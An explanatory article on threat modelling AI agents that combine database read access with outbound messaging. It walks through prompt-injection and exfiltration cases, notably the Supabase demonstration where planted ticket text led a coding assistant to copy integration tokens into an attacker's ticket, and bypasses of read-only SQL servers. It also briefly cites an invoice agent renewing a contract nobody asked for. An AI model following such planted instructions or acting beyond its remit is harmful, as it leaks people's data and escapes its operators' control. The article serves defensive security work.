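# Threat modelling for AI agents: finding dangerous combinations of database read access and outbound messaging

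## Agents, tools and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query or an email sender. Companies now connect agents to customer records, internal documents, mailboxes and public websites, and each connection has its own permission. Someone who reviews these permissions one at a time can find each one acceptable and still approve an agent that leaks the customer database by reading it with one tool and sending it with another. Security teams can use threat modelling, a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system, to look for such combinations before deployment.

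The software developer Willison (2025) avoided the word "agent" for years and collected 211 competing definitions of it on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, he chose a short one for agents built on large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from five countries also include memory, outside data sources and planning workflows in their description. The loop is the first part to understand when studying leaks.

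### How a tool call works

The model never runs anything itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a request in a fixed format that ordinary software can act on. The loop has five steps, given here as in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
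2. The model responds with a final answer or with a tool request: the name of a tool and the arguments to call it with.
3. If there is a tool request, the application runs the operation, whether that means querying a database or sending an email.
4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's response and the tool's output.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops requesting tools.

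A company can refuse a tool call at step 3, because its own code handles the model's request before anything reaches the outside world. However, some tools, including web search and web fetch, can run on the model provider's servers, in a loop that doesn't involve the application. One request from the application may trigger several searches, which have usually finished by the time the response arrives. A company that plans to inspect every call before it runs needs to know which of its tools work this way.

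Most of the problems start at step 4, when the application sends back everything so far with the latest tool output added at the end.

### One context for the whole session

A model's context window is the text it can draw on when it writes its next response. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists its contents as the operator's standing instructions, every message, every tool result, images and documents, and the tool definitions. Earlier turns stay in full as new ones are added. Several current models have room for a million tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. If a customer record takes up fifty tokens, which is a rough guess, a million tokens can hold about 20,000 records.

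A session is one run of the agent with one context window, in which anything the model reads can influence anything it does later. A customer's address returned by the second tool call is still available when the model writes the arguments for the thirtieth. The context window does not separate text fit only for internal use from text fit to publish. A developer can write a rule about this into the instructions, and the model may well follow it, but the rule is also just text in the same window.

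Anthropic offers two features that remove material from a session to save space. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, and tool-result clearing deletes old tool outputs. Neither is a dependable security boundary, because a summary can keep a sensitive email address, and clearing comes too late if the model has already copied the data into a draft. It is safer to assume that anything that entered the session is still there.

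### MCP: tools from many sources

Developers can write every tool themselves or use ready-made ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom integration, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agents that query databases are already routine in places. In the same announcement, a director at Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, said that agents made nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

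An MCP setup consists of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates clients, and each client connects to exactly one server, which might offer tools for a database or a mail system. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes a privacy principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This protects users from a server that tries to read more than it should, but it doesn't prevent the leak considered here. The host gathers the context from all its clients in one place, so the model can copy text from the database server to the messaging server even when the two are fully isolated from each other.

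This kind of copying is also how the protocol is meant to work. The July 2026 version dropped the protocol's own "sessions", which tied together a series of requests from one client to one server and were different from an agent's session. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model includes in the next call. The Model Context Protocol's tool specification describes this pattern. Because useful agents routinely move data from one tool's output into another tool's input, a defender cannot treat this as a sign of something wrong.

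The same specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them by itself. There "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call, but "SHOULD" in a standards document marks a recommendation, so an application can follow the protocol without such a human.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in content the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

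David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn colleagues against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. SQL is the language most programs use to query databases, and SQL injection is an old attack in which a malicious entry in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, wherever they came from. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train models to give them less weight, which lowers the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. David C therefore advises designing for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every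 tool the agent has.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a party who is not allowed to have it. It requires no intent, so an agent can exfiltrate data by being helpful. Deliberate theft follows a well-known pattern. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the dangerous combination as private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

*Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such an attack can use several MCP tools at once. Earlier work mostly looked at one server or tool at a time, which limits the attacker to what that server can do. For example, an injected instruction cannot make a web-fetching tool open private files. But when a file reader and an email sender are in the same session, the attacker can use one to read private files and the other to send them out. The paper assumes that the attacker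 cannot compromise the host, the model or any server, or tamper with the traffic between them. The attack it describes still works, so a security review that certifies each component separately would have passed every one.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what can go wrong, what its owners will do about it and whether that was enough. The usual form comes from four questions, paraphrased here from the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners:

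- What is the system that the team is building or running?
- Which things could go wrong with it?
- How will the team deal with each of them?
- Was the work good enough?

The wording of the last question varies. The Manifesto uses the phrase "a good enough job", while *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) uses "Did we do a good job?" The difference matters for an agent with a dozen tools, because aiming for "good enough" means accepting that some risk will remain, and the team has to decide how much.

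The Manifesto also warns against the "hero threat modeler", the belief that finding threats takes an unusual mind. The temptation to rely on such a person is strong with tool combinations. A clever reviewer looks down the list, spots two or three alarming pairs and stops. Those pairs may well be dangerous, but the reviewer can't tell whether there are others.

### A support agent with ten tools

Take an online shop that wants an agent to help its customer-support staff. ("Support agent" here always means the software, never a member of staff.) The shop gives it ten tools:

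1. Database query: runs read-only queries over three tables, which hold orders, customers and support tickets.
2. Wiki search: searches the company's internal wiki and returns matching pages.
3. Inbox reading: returns messages from the support mailbox.
4. Web fetch: takes a web address and returns the content of the page.
5. Status post: publishes a message on the company's public status channel.
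6. Email: sends a message to a given address.
7. Ticket reply: adds a reply to a support ticket, which goes to the customer who opened it.
8. Calendar invitation: creates an event and invites people to it.
9. Clock: returns the current date and time.
10. Calculator: does arithmetic.

Each of these tools has an ordinary business use. The agent fetches web pages to track parcels and sends calendar invitations to book calls with unhappy customers. This would still seem to go beyond the Australian guidance, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance evidently anticipates that companies will go further, because one of its cautionary scenarios has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information.

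Now suppose that a fault at the payment provider charges some customers twice. The support manager tells the agent to find out which orders the fault affected and post an update on the status channel. The agent calls the database query tool, which adds 38 rows to its context, each with an order number, a name, an email address and an amount. The agent then uses the status tool to post a friendly message explaining that the company knows about the double charges and that refunds are on their way. It includes a list of the affected customers so that people can check whether they are on it. Anyone with a web browser can now read 38 names and email addresses, along with what each person spent.

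The shop had permitted both calls. Support work is nearly impossible without access to the customers table, and the read-only restriction held because no record changed. The status tool accepted a message from an authorised caller, as intended. Each permission covered a single call, and none covered passing text from the first call to the second. The MCP specification recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent accidental leaks. With that step, the manager might have caught this leak, but only by reading to the end of the message.

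Real agents have caused similar leaks. In September 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots, some showing customer records, into public code repositories. The week before, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted online more than 50 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026).

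The closest match to the shop example that involves an attacker is a 2025 demonstration by a team at General Analysis, which used the MCP server of the database company Supabase. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. The assistant's database account bypasses the rules that normally restrict which rows a user may see. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the planted instructions were to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could read. This exact attack would not work on the shop's agent, because its query tool cannot write to the database. But the agent can also reply to tickets, so it could send private data to an attacker who had opened one.

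That route is easy to miss when reviewing only the database permissions, and there may be others. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The cyber agencies caution that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so the shop cannot check only the sequences it had in mind when it wrote the list. It needs a way to identify the dangerous combinations and to know that it has not missed one.

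## How threat modelling an agent differs from threat modelling an ordinary application

The online shop has to find every dangerous combination among its agent's ten tools. Its security team will probably start with the method it already uses for websites and payment systems, which is to draw the system, mark where trust changes, and check each part against a standard list of threats. That method finds problems in the support agent but can easily miss the leak on the status channel.

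### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, such as customers. Processes are running software, data stores hold information, and arrows called data flows connect them all. The team then draws trust boundaries between parts with different owners or privileges. Data typically crosses one when a request from the internet reaches the shop's server. Reviewers examine these crossings most closely.

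Many teams identify threats using STRIDE, a list of six categories that Microsoft developed in the late 1990s. In the most common version, the team checks each element of the diagram in turn. A process can face all six kinds of threat, but for a data flow, reviewers usually consider only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

On the shop's diagram, the staff, the customers and the authors of outside web pages are external entities. The agent and its ten tools are processes, while the database, wiki and mailbox are data stores. An afternoon with STRIDE might produce findings like these:

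| Category | Meaning | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger emails the support mailbox in a customer's name and asks about an order. |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone edits a wiki page, and the agent quotes a false refund policy. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | Every query runs under one shared account, so the logs don't show which employee asked for it. |
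| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | The query tool returns every column of the customers table, though support work needs only a few. |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | The agent repeats a slow query and holds up orders on the website. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A ticket contains an instruction, and the agent carries it out with the shop's permissions. |

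These are worth finding, and some are easy to fix. The shop can log which employee triggered each query and hide the columns that aren't needed for support work.

### The leak between two arrows

The diagram also shows both steps of the status-channel leak. One arrow, labelled "order records", runs from the database query tool to the agent. Another, labelled "status messages", runs from the agent to the status tool. A reviewer who checks each arrow for information disclosure passes the first because the connection is encrypted and ends inside the company. The reviewer also passes the second, which leads to a public channel, because status messages are supposed to be public.

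In an ordinary application, the reviewer could rely on those labels. A programmer would have written the code that builds the status message, and if it only inserts the number of affected orders into a template, no customer's name can reach the channel. The agent has no such code, so any text in its context can end up in the arguments of any call. An accurate diagram would therefore need an arrow from each tool's output to every other tool's input, 90 arrows in all.

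A competent reviewer using STRIDE would record the leak as information disclosure by the agent, but the entry would be something like "the agent may disclose customer data", with no mention of which tools are involved. Checking ten tools and the agent against STRIDE's six categories produces 66 questions, none of which is about two tools at once.

Critics of STRIDE tend to complain instead that it leaves out threats particular to AI. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers it a good starting point for agents but says that it does not cover threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used guidance on software security, likewise says in *Agentic AI* (2025) that methods such as STRIDE need expanding for AI. More categories may well help with other threats, but STRIDE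 already has the right category for the shop's leak. Its weakness there is that it reviews one element at a time.

### How new are the differences?

Ordinary software follows paths its developers laid down, whereas an agent chooses its next tool while it runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. Company rules may permit both the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. Conventional software would have stopped because the renewal matched none of its rules.

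Threat modellers could never count on requests arriving in a fixed order, because visitors to a website can send them in any sequence, and security testers routinely try sequences the designers didn't intend. But a website visitor has only a visitor's permissions, while the agent has the shop's, and a visitor's text can influence how the agent uses them. The shop should therefore assume that any permitted call can follow any other, unless software outside the model prevents it.

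Visitors have this influence because data can act as instruction, which is an old problem too. David C traces SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) to the same fault. In the threat model, the team can write down a fix for SQL injection and move on, but it has no such fix for prompt injection, so it must also work out what a successful injection could do with the agent's tools. David C is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly, and of any product whose makers say it can "stop" the attack. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build agents without planning for prompt injection.

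A third possible difference is that an agent often has more authority than the person whose text it is processing. In OWASP's example, an attacker who cannot query a database tricks an agent into running the query. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

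Hardy proposed that users give the compiler a permission along with the file name, so that it would write the debugging output with the user's authority and the statistics with its own. This is much harder with an agent, because once a manager's request and a stranger's ticket are in the same context, nobody can say for certain which of them caused the next call. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He also relays a blunter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, after opening a customer's ticket, the shop's agent could look up only that customer's orders.

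That is a good rule against attackers, but it would not have prevented the status-channel leak. The manager was allowed to read the orders and post updates, and no attacker was involved.

Agents can also behave differently when given the same input twice. This hardly affects the list of threats, because a threat model records what could happen, but it makes the team's tests less conclusive. If an agent leaks data in 1% of runs, the chance that a hundred test runs show no leak is 0.99^100, or about 37%. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, *n* independent runs without a failure put the true failure rate below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the shop's agent could still be leaking in one conversation out of a hundred. An attacker can also keep rewording a message until something works, so the tests may make the agent look safer than it is. David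 C advises designers to put more weight on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary code that blocks a forbidden call whatever text the model produces.

The most important difference for the shop is that software checks permission one call at a time, while the harm may come from the sequence of calls. OWASP warns that agents can chain tools to get past the limits of each one, for instance by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a reply that a user sees. Accountants have long dealt with the same problem through separation of duties, which means that the clerk who approves an invoice should not also issue the payment, even though both tasks are legitimate. David Clark and David Wilson made this principle central to their 1987 model of commercial computer security.

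Separation of duties applies to agents too, but the usual setup violates it. Companies separate duties by giving them to different people, whereas the shop has given ten tools to one agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists separation of duties among the defences against EchoLeak, an attack in which an incoming email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data. The shop could do this by running two agents, one with access to the database and one with access to the status channel. That helps only if the first agent can't pass customer records to the second. The team also still needs the list of dangerous combinations to know which duties to separate.

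### What recent guidance adds

OpenAI's guide keeps the established methods, recommending STRIDE alongside ATLAS and ATT&CK, two catalogues of attackers' techniques from the research organisation MITRE. In OpenAI's view, the larger change is to treat the agent as an actor within the company as well as a service that calls a model. On the shop's diagram, the agent would then look more like an employee with a login than a piece of code. It would have its own identity, logs and limits, and the team would not assume that it behaves as its designers intended.

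The team then traces the path from low-trust input to a consequential effect and looks for an independent boundary, a control outside the model that limits the effect. OpenAI illustrates this with a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. Text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. Repository rules should block both changes, and the agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach the live product.

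The same exercise would work well for the shop on routes that start with a customer's ticket. It is less suited to the status-channel leak, which started with a manager's reasonable request. OpenAI says that limits must hold even when the agent is merely mistaken, but a team that starts every trace at a low-trust input will miss that case.

The guide gives three measures of reach and harm that help with ranking. Its most relevant other advice is to review each capability "alone and in combination". It names two dangerous combinations: access to sensitive data with external sending, and a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, with unrestricted outbound network access. OpenAI wants tests of combinations to be "first-class security tests" and asks for a fresh review when an update gives a read-only connector a new action. This advice is sound, but two examples don't show how to find other dangerous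 combinations, and the guide also suggests modelling components separately before looking at the whole. The shop missed the leak because it approved its ten tools separately.

OWASP offers categories. Its Top 10 for agents came out in December 2025, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the entries, glossed here in plain terms:

1. Agent goal hijack: hidden instructions redirect the agent.
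2. Tool misuse: the agent uses legitimate tools to harmful effect.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: leaked or inherited credentials give the agent more access than anyone intended.
4. Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities: the agent relies on a malicious or compromised outside component.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent produces or runs harmful code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: planted information affects the agent's later behaviour.
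7. Insecure inter-agent communication: attackers forge or alter messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: one false signal spreads through a chain of automated systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and may conceal what it has done.

Theft from the shop's database could fall under both of the first two entries. Sotiropoulos describes tool misuse as a harmful sequence of legitimate calls that remains "in policy". In one example, an attacker tricks an agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email or webhook tool (a webhook is an automatic message to a web address) to send a summary and the affected data outside. This closely resembles the shop's problem, but a reviewer must still work out which sequences of the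 ten tools fit the description.

OWASP's longer document has a decision path of six yes-or-no questions about whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement and works with other agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats. Under tools, one scenario has an attacker chaining a customer-service agent's tools to extract valuable customer records and email them out. Following the path would certainly alert the shop to this kind of attack. But the answer to the tools question is "yes" both for the shop's agent and for one with only a database query and a calculator, so it can't show which of them is dangerous.

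Huang's alternative to STRIDE is a framework called MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

The team lists the threats in each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers, including sensitive data from one layer that becomes visible through another. This improves on checking each element separately, and could lead the shop's team to ask whether customer data in the second layer might escape through an application in the seventh. But the seventh layer has only one entry for "agent tool misuse", which would have to cover all ten tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the framework to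 ten layers in three domains. The extra layers may help to locate a threat, but the team would still have to list the combinations of tools separately.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. It asked for public comments in January in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), the most common concrete requests included a deterministic policy layer, least privilege across tools and an "overlay" for agents. An overlay is a selection from NIST's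 general catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system.

The January outline for NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists five planned documents, the last of them on single-agent and multi-agent systems. The series should be final in 2027. Overlays can give the shop a checklist of controls, but the checklist will not necessarily reveal dangerous combinations of access. For example, least privilege means giving each tool only the access it needs. If the shop applies it tool by tool, the agent keeps access to both the customers table and the status channel, because support work needs both.

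### Older methods that handle combinations

Two older pieces of research deal with combinations directly. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of information flow gives every piece of data a security class. The notation A → B means that data of class A may flow to a place of class B. A second operation, A ⊕ B, gives the least restrictive class that is still at least as strict as both A and B. If a program computes a result from several inputs, the result may go to a destination only when

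class(input 1) ⊕ class(input 2) ⊕ … → class(destination).

The arrow relation is transitive, meaning that if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A chain of permitted flows therefore never produces a forbidden one, whereas the shop's separate permissions may combine to allow a forbidden flow.

To apply this to the support agent, suppose there are two classes, Public and Customer. Public data may flow anywhere, but Customer data may flow only to places of class Customer. If the manager's request is Public and the 38 database rows are Customer, their combined class is Public ⊕ Customer, which is Customer. The status channel is Public, and the flow Customer → Public is not permitted, so the software blocks the post regardless of its wording.

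This would have prevented the leak, but it would also have blocked an apology with no names in it. In an ordinary program, each variable can have its own class, so harmless values can still be published. A language model draws on its whole context, so the only safe assumption is that everything it writes has the strictest class of any data it has read in the session. Once the agent had read the customers table, it couldn't post anything publicly for the rest of the session. Some companies might accept that, but the shop wanted an agent that could investigate a fault and then announce it.

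The other precedent is closer to a listing method. In 2009 William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel published Kirin, a security check for Android phones. At the time, users saw a list of permissions when they installed an app, and each permission could look reasonable on its own. Kirin compared the whole set with nine rules, most of which described dangerous combinations. One rule rejected any app that could read the state of the phone, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could record calls and send them out.

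The researchers ran the nine rules on 311 popular apps, and ten apps broke at least one. Five of the ten had dangerous functions that called for extreme caution, while the other five had reasonable uses for the permissions they asked for. A match is therefore a reason to look closer, not proof of a problem. The rules also came from the researchers' own analysis of Android, so they would miss a dangerous combination the researchers had not thought of.

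Kirin is useful for agents because it looked at what an app's permissions made possible and didn't have to predict what the app would do. The shop can do the same without knowing which tool its agent will call next. More recent software for "toxic flow analysis" applies a similar idea to agents. But Android had a fixed set of permissions with known meanings, while the shop's tools have whatever names their developers gave them. A reviewer can't tell from the name "web fetch" or "calendar invitation" whether the tool can carry customer data out of the company. Before the shop can write a Kirin-style rule, it has to work out what each tool can read and whom it can reach.

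## Database read access: what "read-only" does and does not promise

The support agent's first tool runs read-only queries over the shop's orders, customers and tickets. Read-only access stops the agent from deleting an order or changing a price, which may reassure a reviewer, but the agent can still leak the data it reads.

A private-data source, labelled P, is a tool that can bring data into the agent's context that some outsiders are not allowed to see. The label depends on who counts as an outsider and on everything the tool could return, including results of queries nobody at the shop expects. The orders table is private because a customer may see her own order but not her neighbour's, even though somebody outside the company already knows what is in each row.

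Tool names are a poor guide to the label. The MCP server from Supabase, the database company in the 2025 demonstration, has a tool that returns API keys. It sounds alarming but doesn't get P, because these keys are safe to put in code that runs on customers' devices. Another tool retrieves service logs for debugging. A careful reviewer would give that one P, because logs of a live system often contain email addresses and fragments of requests.

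For the tool that runs SQL, the term "read-only" merges four questions:

- Which rows and columns can the tool reach?
- Can a query do anything besides return rows?
- Who wrote the text in those rows?
- What could someone do with the results?

A read-only setting usually answers part of the second question and none of the others.

### Which rows and columns the tool can reach

Suppose the shop uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database. Every connection runs under a role, an account with its own privileges. An administrator can let a role read whole tables or only certain columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a user table in which ordinary users can read every column except the password hashes. If one of them requests all the columns, the query fails.

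Row-level security limits which rows a role can read. The administrator writes a policy, a true-or-false condition such as "this row belongs to the current user", and the database checks it on each row before applying the conditions in the query. Rows that fail the check never reach the agent, whatever SQL the model writes. If the administrator switches on row security without writing a policy, the role can't read any rows. By default, PostgreSQL combines multiple policies with OR, so each added policy can only let more rows through.

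The shop could write a policy that shows the agent only the orders of the customer whose ticket it is handling. The database then needs that customer's identity. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, advises taking the identity from the authenticated session and having the server set it for one transaction at a time. A setting that lasts longer can carry over to the next customer, because servers reuse database connections. This approach works well when the tool runs fixed queries, but it is weaker when the model writes its own SQL, because an ordinary PostgreSQL user can normally change such a setting from inside a query.

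Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row-level security policies, and a table's owner normally does too. Many companies have a service role that bypasses them, a high-privilege account for software that handles everyone's data. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists one named `service_role`, which the company's API uses for this purpose. That is reasonable when a programmer has written code that selects the right rows. If an agent connects with the same role, the model chooses the rows, and the policies don't restrict it.

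A read-only account can block writes without limiting what an agent can read. According to Glama's *Postgres MCP Server Review* (2025), the read-only mode of Supabase's server uses a dedicated database account, which is a more reliable way to stop writes than filtering queries. PostgreSQL has a built-in role that can read every table, and PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* notes that administrators may wish to add BYPASSRLS, which bypasses row-level security, to accounts that receive it. Supabase appears to have given its read-only account both. If so, an agent in read-only mode can't change rows but can still read all of them.

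Google's read-only SQL tool runs each query with the privileges of the database user who signed in, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. This limits a support worker's agent to the data that worker is allowed to see, but an administrator's agent can still read everything.

### Whether a query can do more than read

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL that offered read-only access. For each call, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL blocks writes inside such a transaction, so the design looks sound.

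Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a server whose read-only restriction could be bypassed. The server accepted several SQL statements in a single string, so one statement could close the read-only transaction and any that followed ran with the account's full privileges. Anyone who could influence the model's query could therefore try to delete the database. Datadog classes this as SQL injection, a slightly odd label for a tool designed to run whatever SQL it receives.

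The flaw was in the first release, published on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report and a patch in April 2025. On 29 May 2025 Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the server, along with others it considered unready for production, but it never released the fix as a package. In August people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. A reviewer therefore needs to record the agent's server and version, as well as the mode.

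The patch makes the server accept one statement per call and discard the connection afterwards. Discarding the connection matters because its settings would otherwise carry over to later calls. Datadog showed that an attacker could set a very short time limit on a shared connection, causing other users' queries to fail. An account without write privileges would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have stopped an attacker from changing the time limit.

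Similar flaws have kept turning up. Vivek reports that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand described ways around read-only mode in 14 MCP servers for SQL databases, including MariaDB's official one. Some servers blocked a list of keywords but had left one off. Others let a second statement through or pasted the tool's inputs straight into the SQL. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a tool called `run_sql_readonly` that had a weak keyword list and a connection that allowed multiple statements. Akamai found a server that checked only whether the query began with the word SELECT.

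In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in its own PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes gaps in a list of forbidden inputs that could let crafted SQL change data in read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a worse flaw. Even in the server's default read-only mode, a query could run operating-system commands on the host of some self-managed databases if the agent's role was a superuser or had permission to run programs there.

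AWS fixed both flaws and each time advised connecting through a role that has only the privileges it needs. The database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". This advice seems right, because a filter has to recognise every way of writing a forbidden command, whereas a role without permission to change a table can't change it however the command is written.

A role that can only read may still be able to cause side effects, because a SELECT can call functions that do more than return data. PostgreSQL has built-in functions that let a role with the right permissions cancel other users' queries or disconnect them. Other functions run with the privileges of whoever created them, so they can read tables that the agent's own role can't.

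Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter mode, intended partly for MCP tools, that blocks most functions with side effects unless an administrator allows them. The administrator can set the mode to "on" or "locked". If it is "on", an agent that writes its own SQL can switch it off with a later statement in the same session, so only "locked", which lasts until the session ends, reliably restricts such an agent.

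### Queries that reach the network

Google's stricter mode also blocks foreign data wrappers, extensions that let a query read from an outside system as if it were a local table. A query that uses one can make the database contact another machine.

Some databases can fetch a URL during a query. Apache Doris, an analytics database, can count the rows of a file on GitHub with a single SELECT. Whoever runs the server that receives the request can see the URL. If a query can build that URL from private data, it can send the data outside the company without the agent using a messaging tool.

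Such a login is both a private-data source and an outbound channel (labelled O). A reviewer checking the agent's tool list for read-send pairs would see one read-only database and nothing to pair it with.

ClickHouse, another analytics database, has a function that reads from web addresses. It doesn't work for users whose `readonly` setting is 1 but can work for those whose setting is 2, and an administrator could truthfully describe either login as read-only. The shop should therefore ask which outside systems the database can contact, and have the firewall block outgoing connections from the database server unless there is a reason to allow them. The firewall rule also covers extensions installed later.

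### Who wrote the rows: the Supabase demonstration

Read-only access also does not restrict where the rows came from. Untrusted content, labelled U, is material reaching the agent that someone outside the organisation's control could have written. Company databases contain a lot of it because they store what customers type into forms.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes a 2025 demonstration that the General Analysis team built around a support system with three levels of access. Customers used a public form, and row-level security limited them to creating their own tickets and messages. Support workers could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor, a coding assistant that connected through Supabase's MCP server with the service role.

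The planted instructions told the assistant, Cursor, to read a table of integration tokens and add the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message. The instructions were stored in the database as ordinary text, which a support worker could have read without harm. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, Cursor read the tokens and inserted them into the ticket, and the service role allowed both steps.

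As Pomerium points out, none of this violated any database permission. The attacker's role gained no privileges. The attacker only had to wait for a developer with more access to make a routine request to see recent tickets. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind rely on users combining several MCP servers, but here a single server supplied the private data, the untrusted text and a way to get the data out.

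An attacker can do this through any form that saves text where an agent will later read it, not just a ticket system. Researchers used a sales-enquiry form in a similar way against Salesforce's agents.

### How well Supabase's reply holds up

Supabase answered in September 2025 that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which stayed "fully enforced", although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. This is correct, but it shouldn't reassure anyone. The policies exempt the service role by design, so they protected the tokens from the attacker's account but not from the developer's assistant.

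The company also wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. There is no reason to doubt this, and General Analysis had shown its attack in a test system. But the absence of reports is weak evidence that no leak occurred. The assistant's queries would appear in the logs as permitted queries from a legitimate account, so a victim could easily miss them.

Willison is right that read-only mode removes one leg of the attack. In the demonstration, the tokens left through a database write, which read-only mode would have blocked. Supabase is also right that the injection risk remains, and it called prompt injection the "number one concern" even with that mode on. The assistant would still have read the attacker's instructions and could still have fetched the tokens. If it also had an email tool, as the shop's agent does, it could have emailed them out.

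Supabase also says in its reply that its other defences reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. The company recommends that people approve each tool call by hand, but expects them to tire of doing so.

Supabase's main advice was never to connect agents to production data (the live data of real customers). This is sound for a coding assistant, because a developer can usually work with invented records. Supabase's current documentation still describes the server as designed only for development and testing, and recommends read-only mode for anyone who must connect it to real data.

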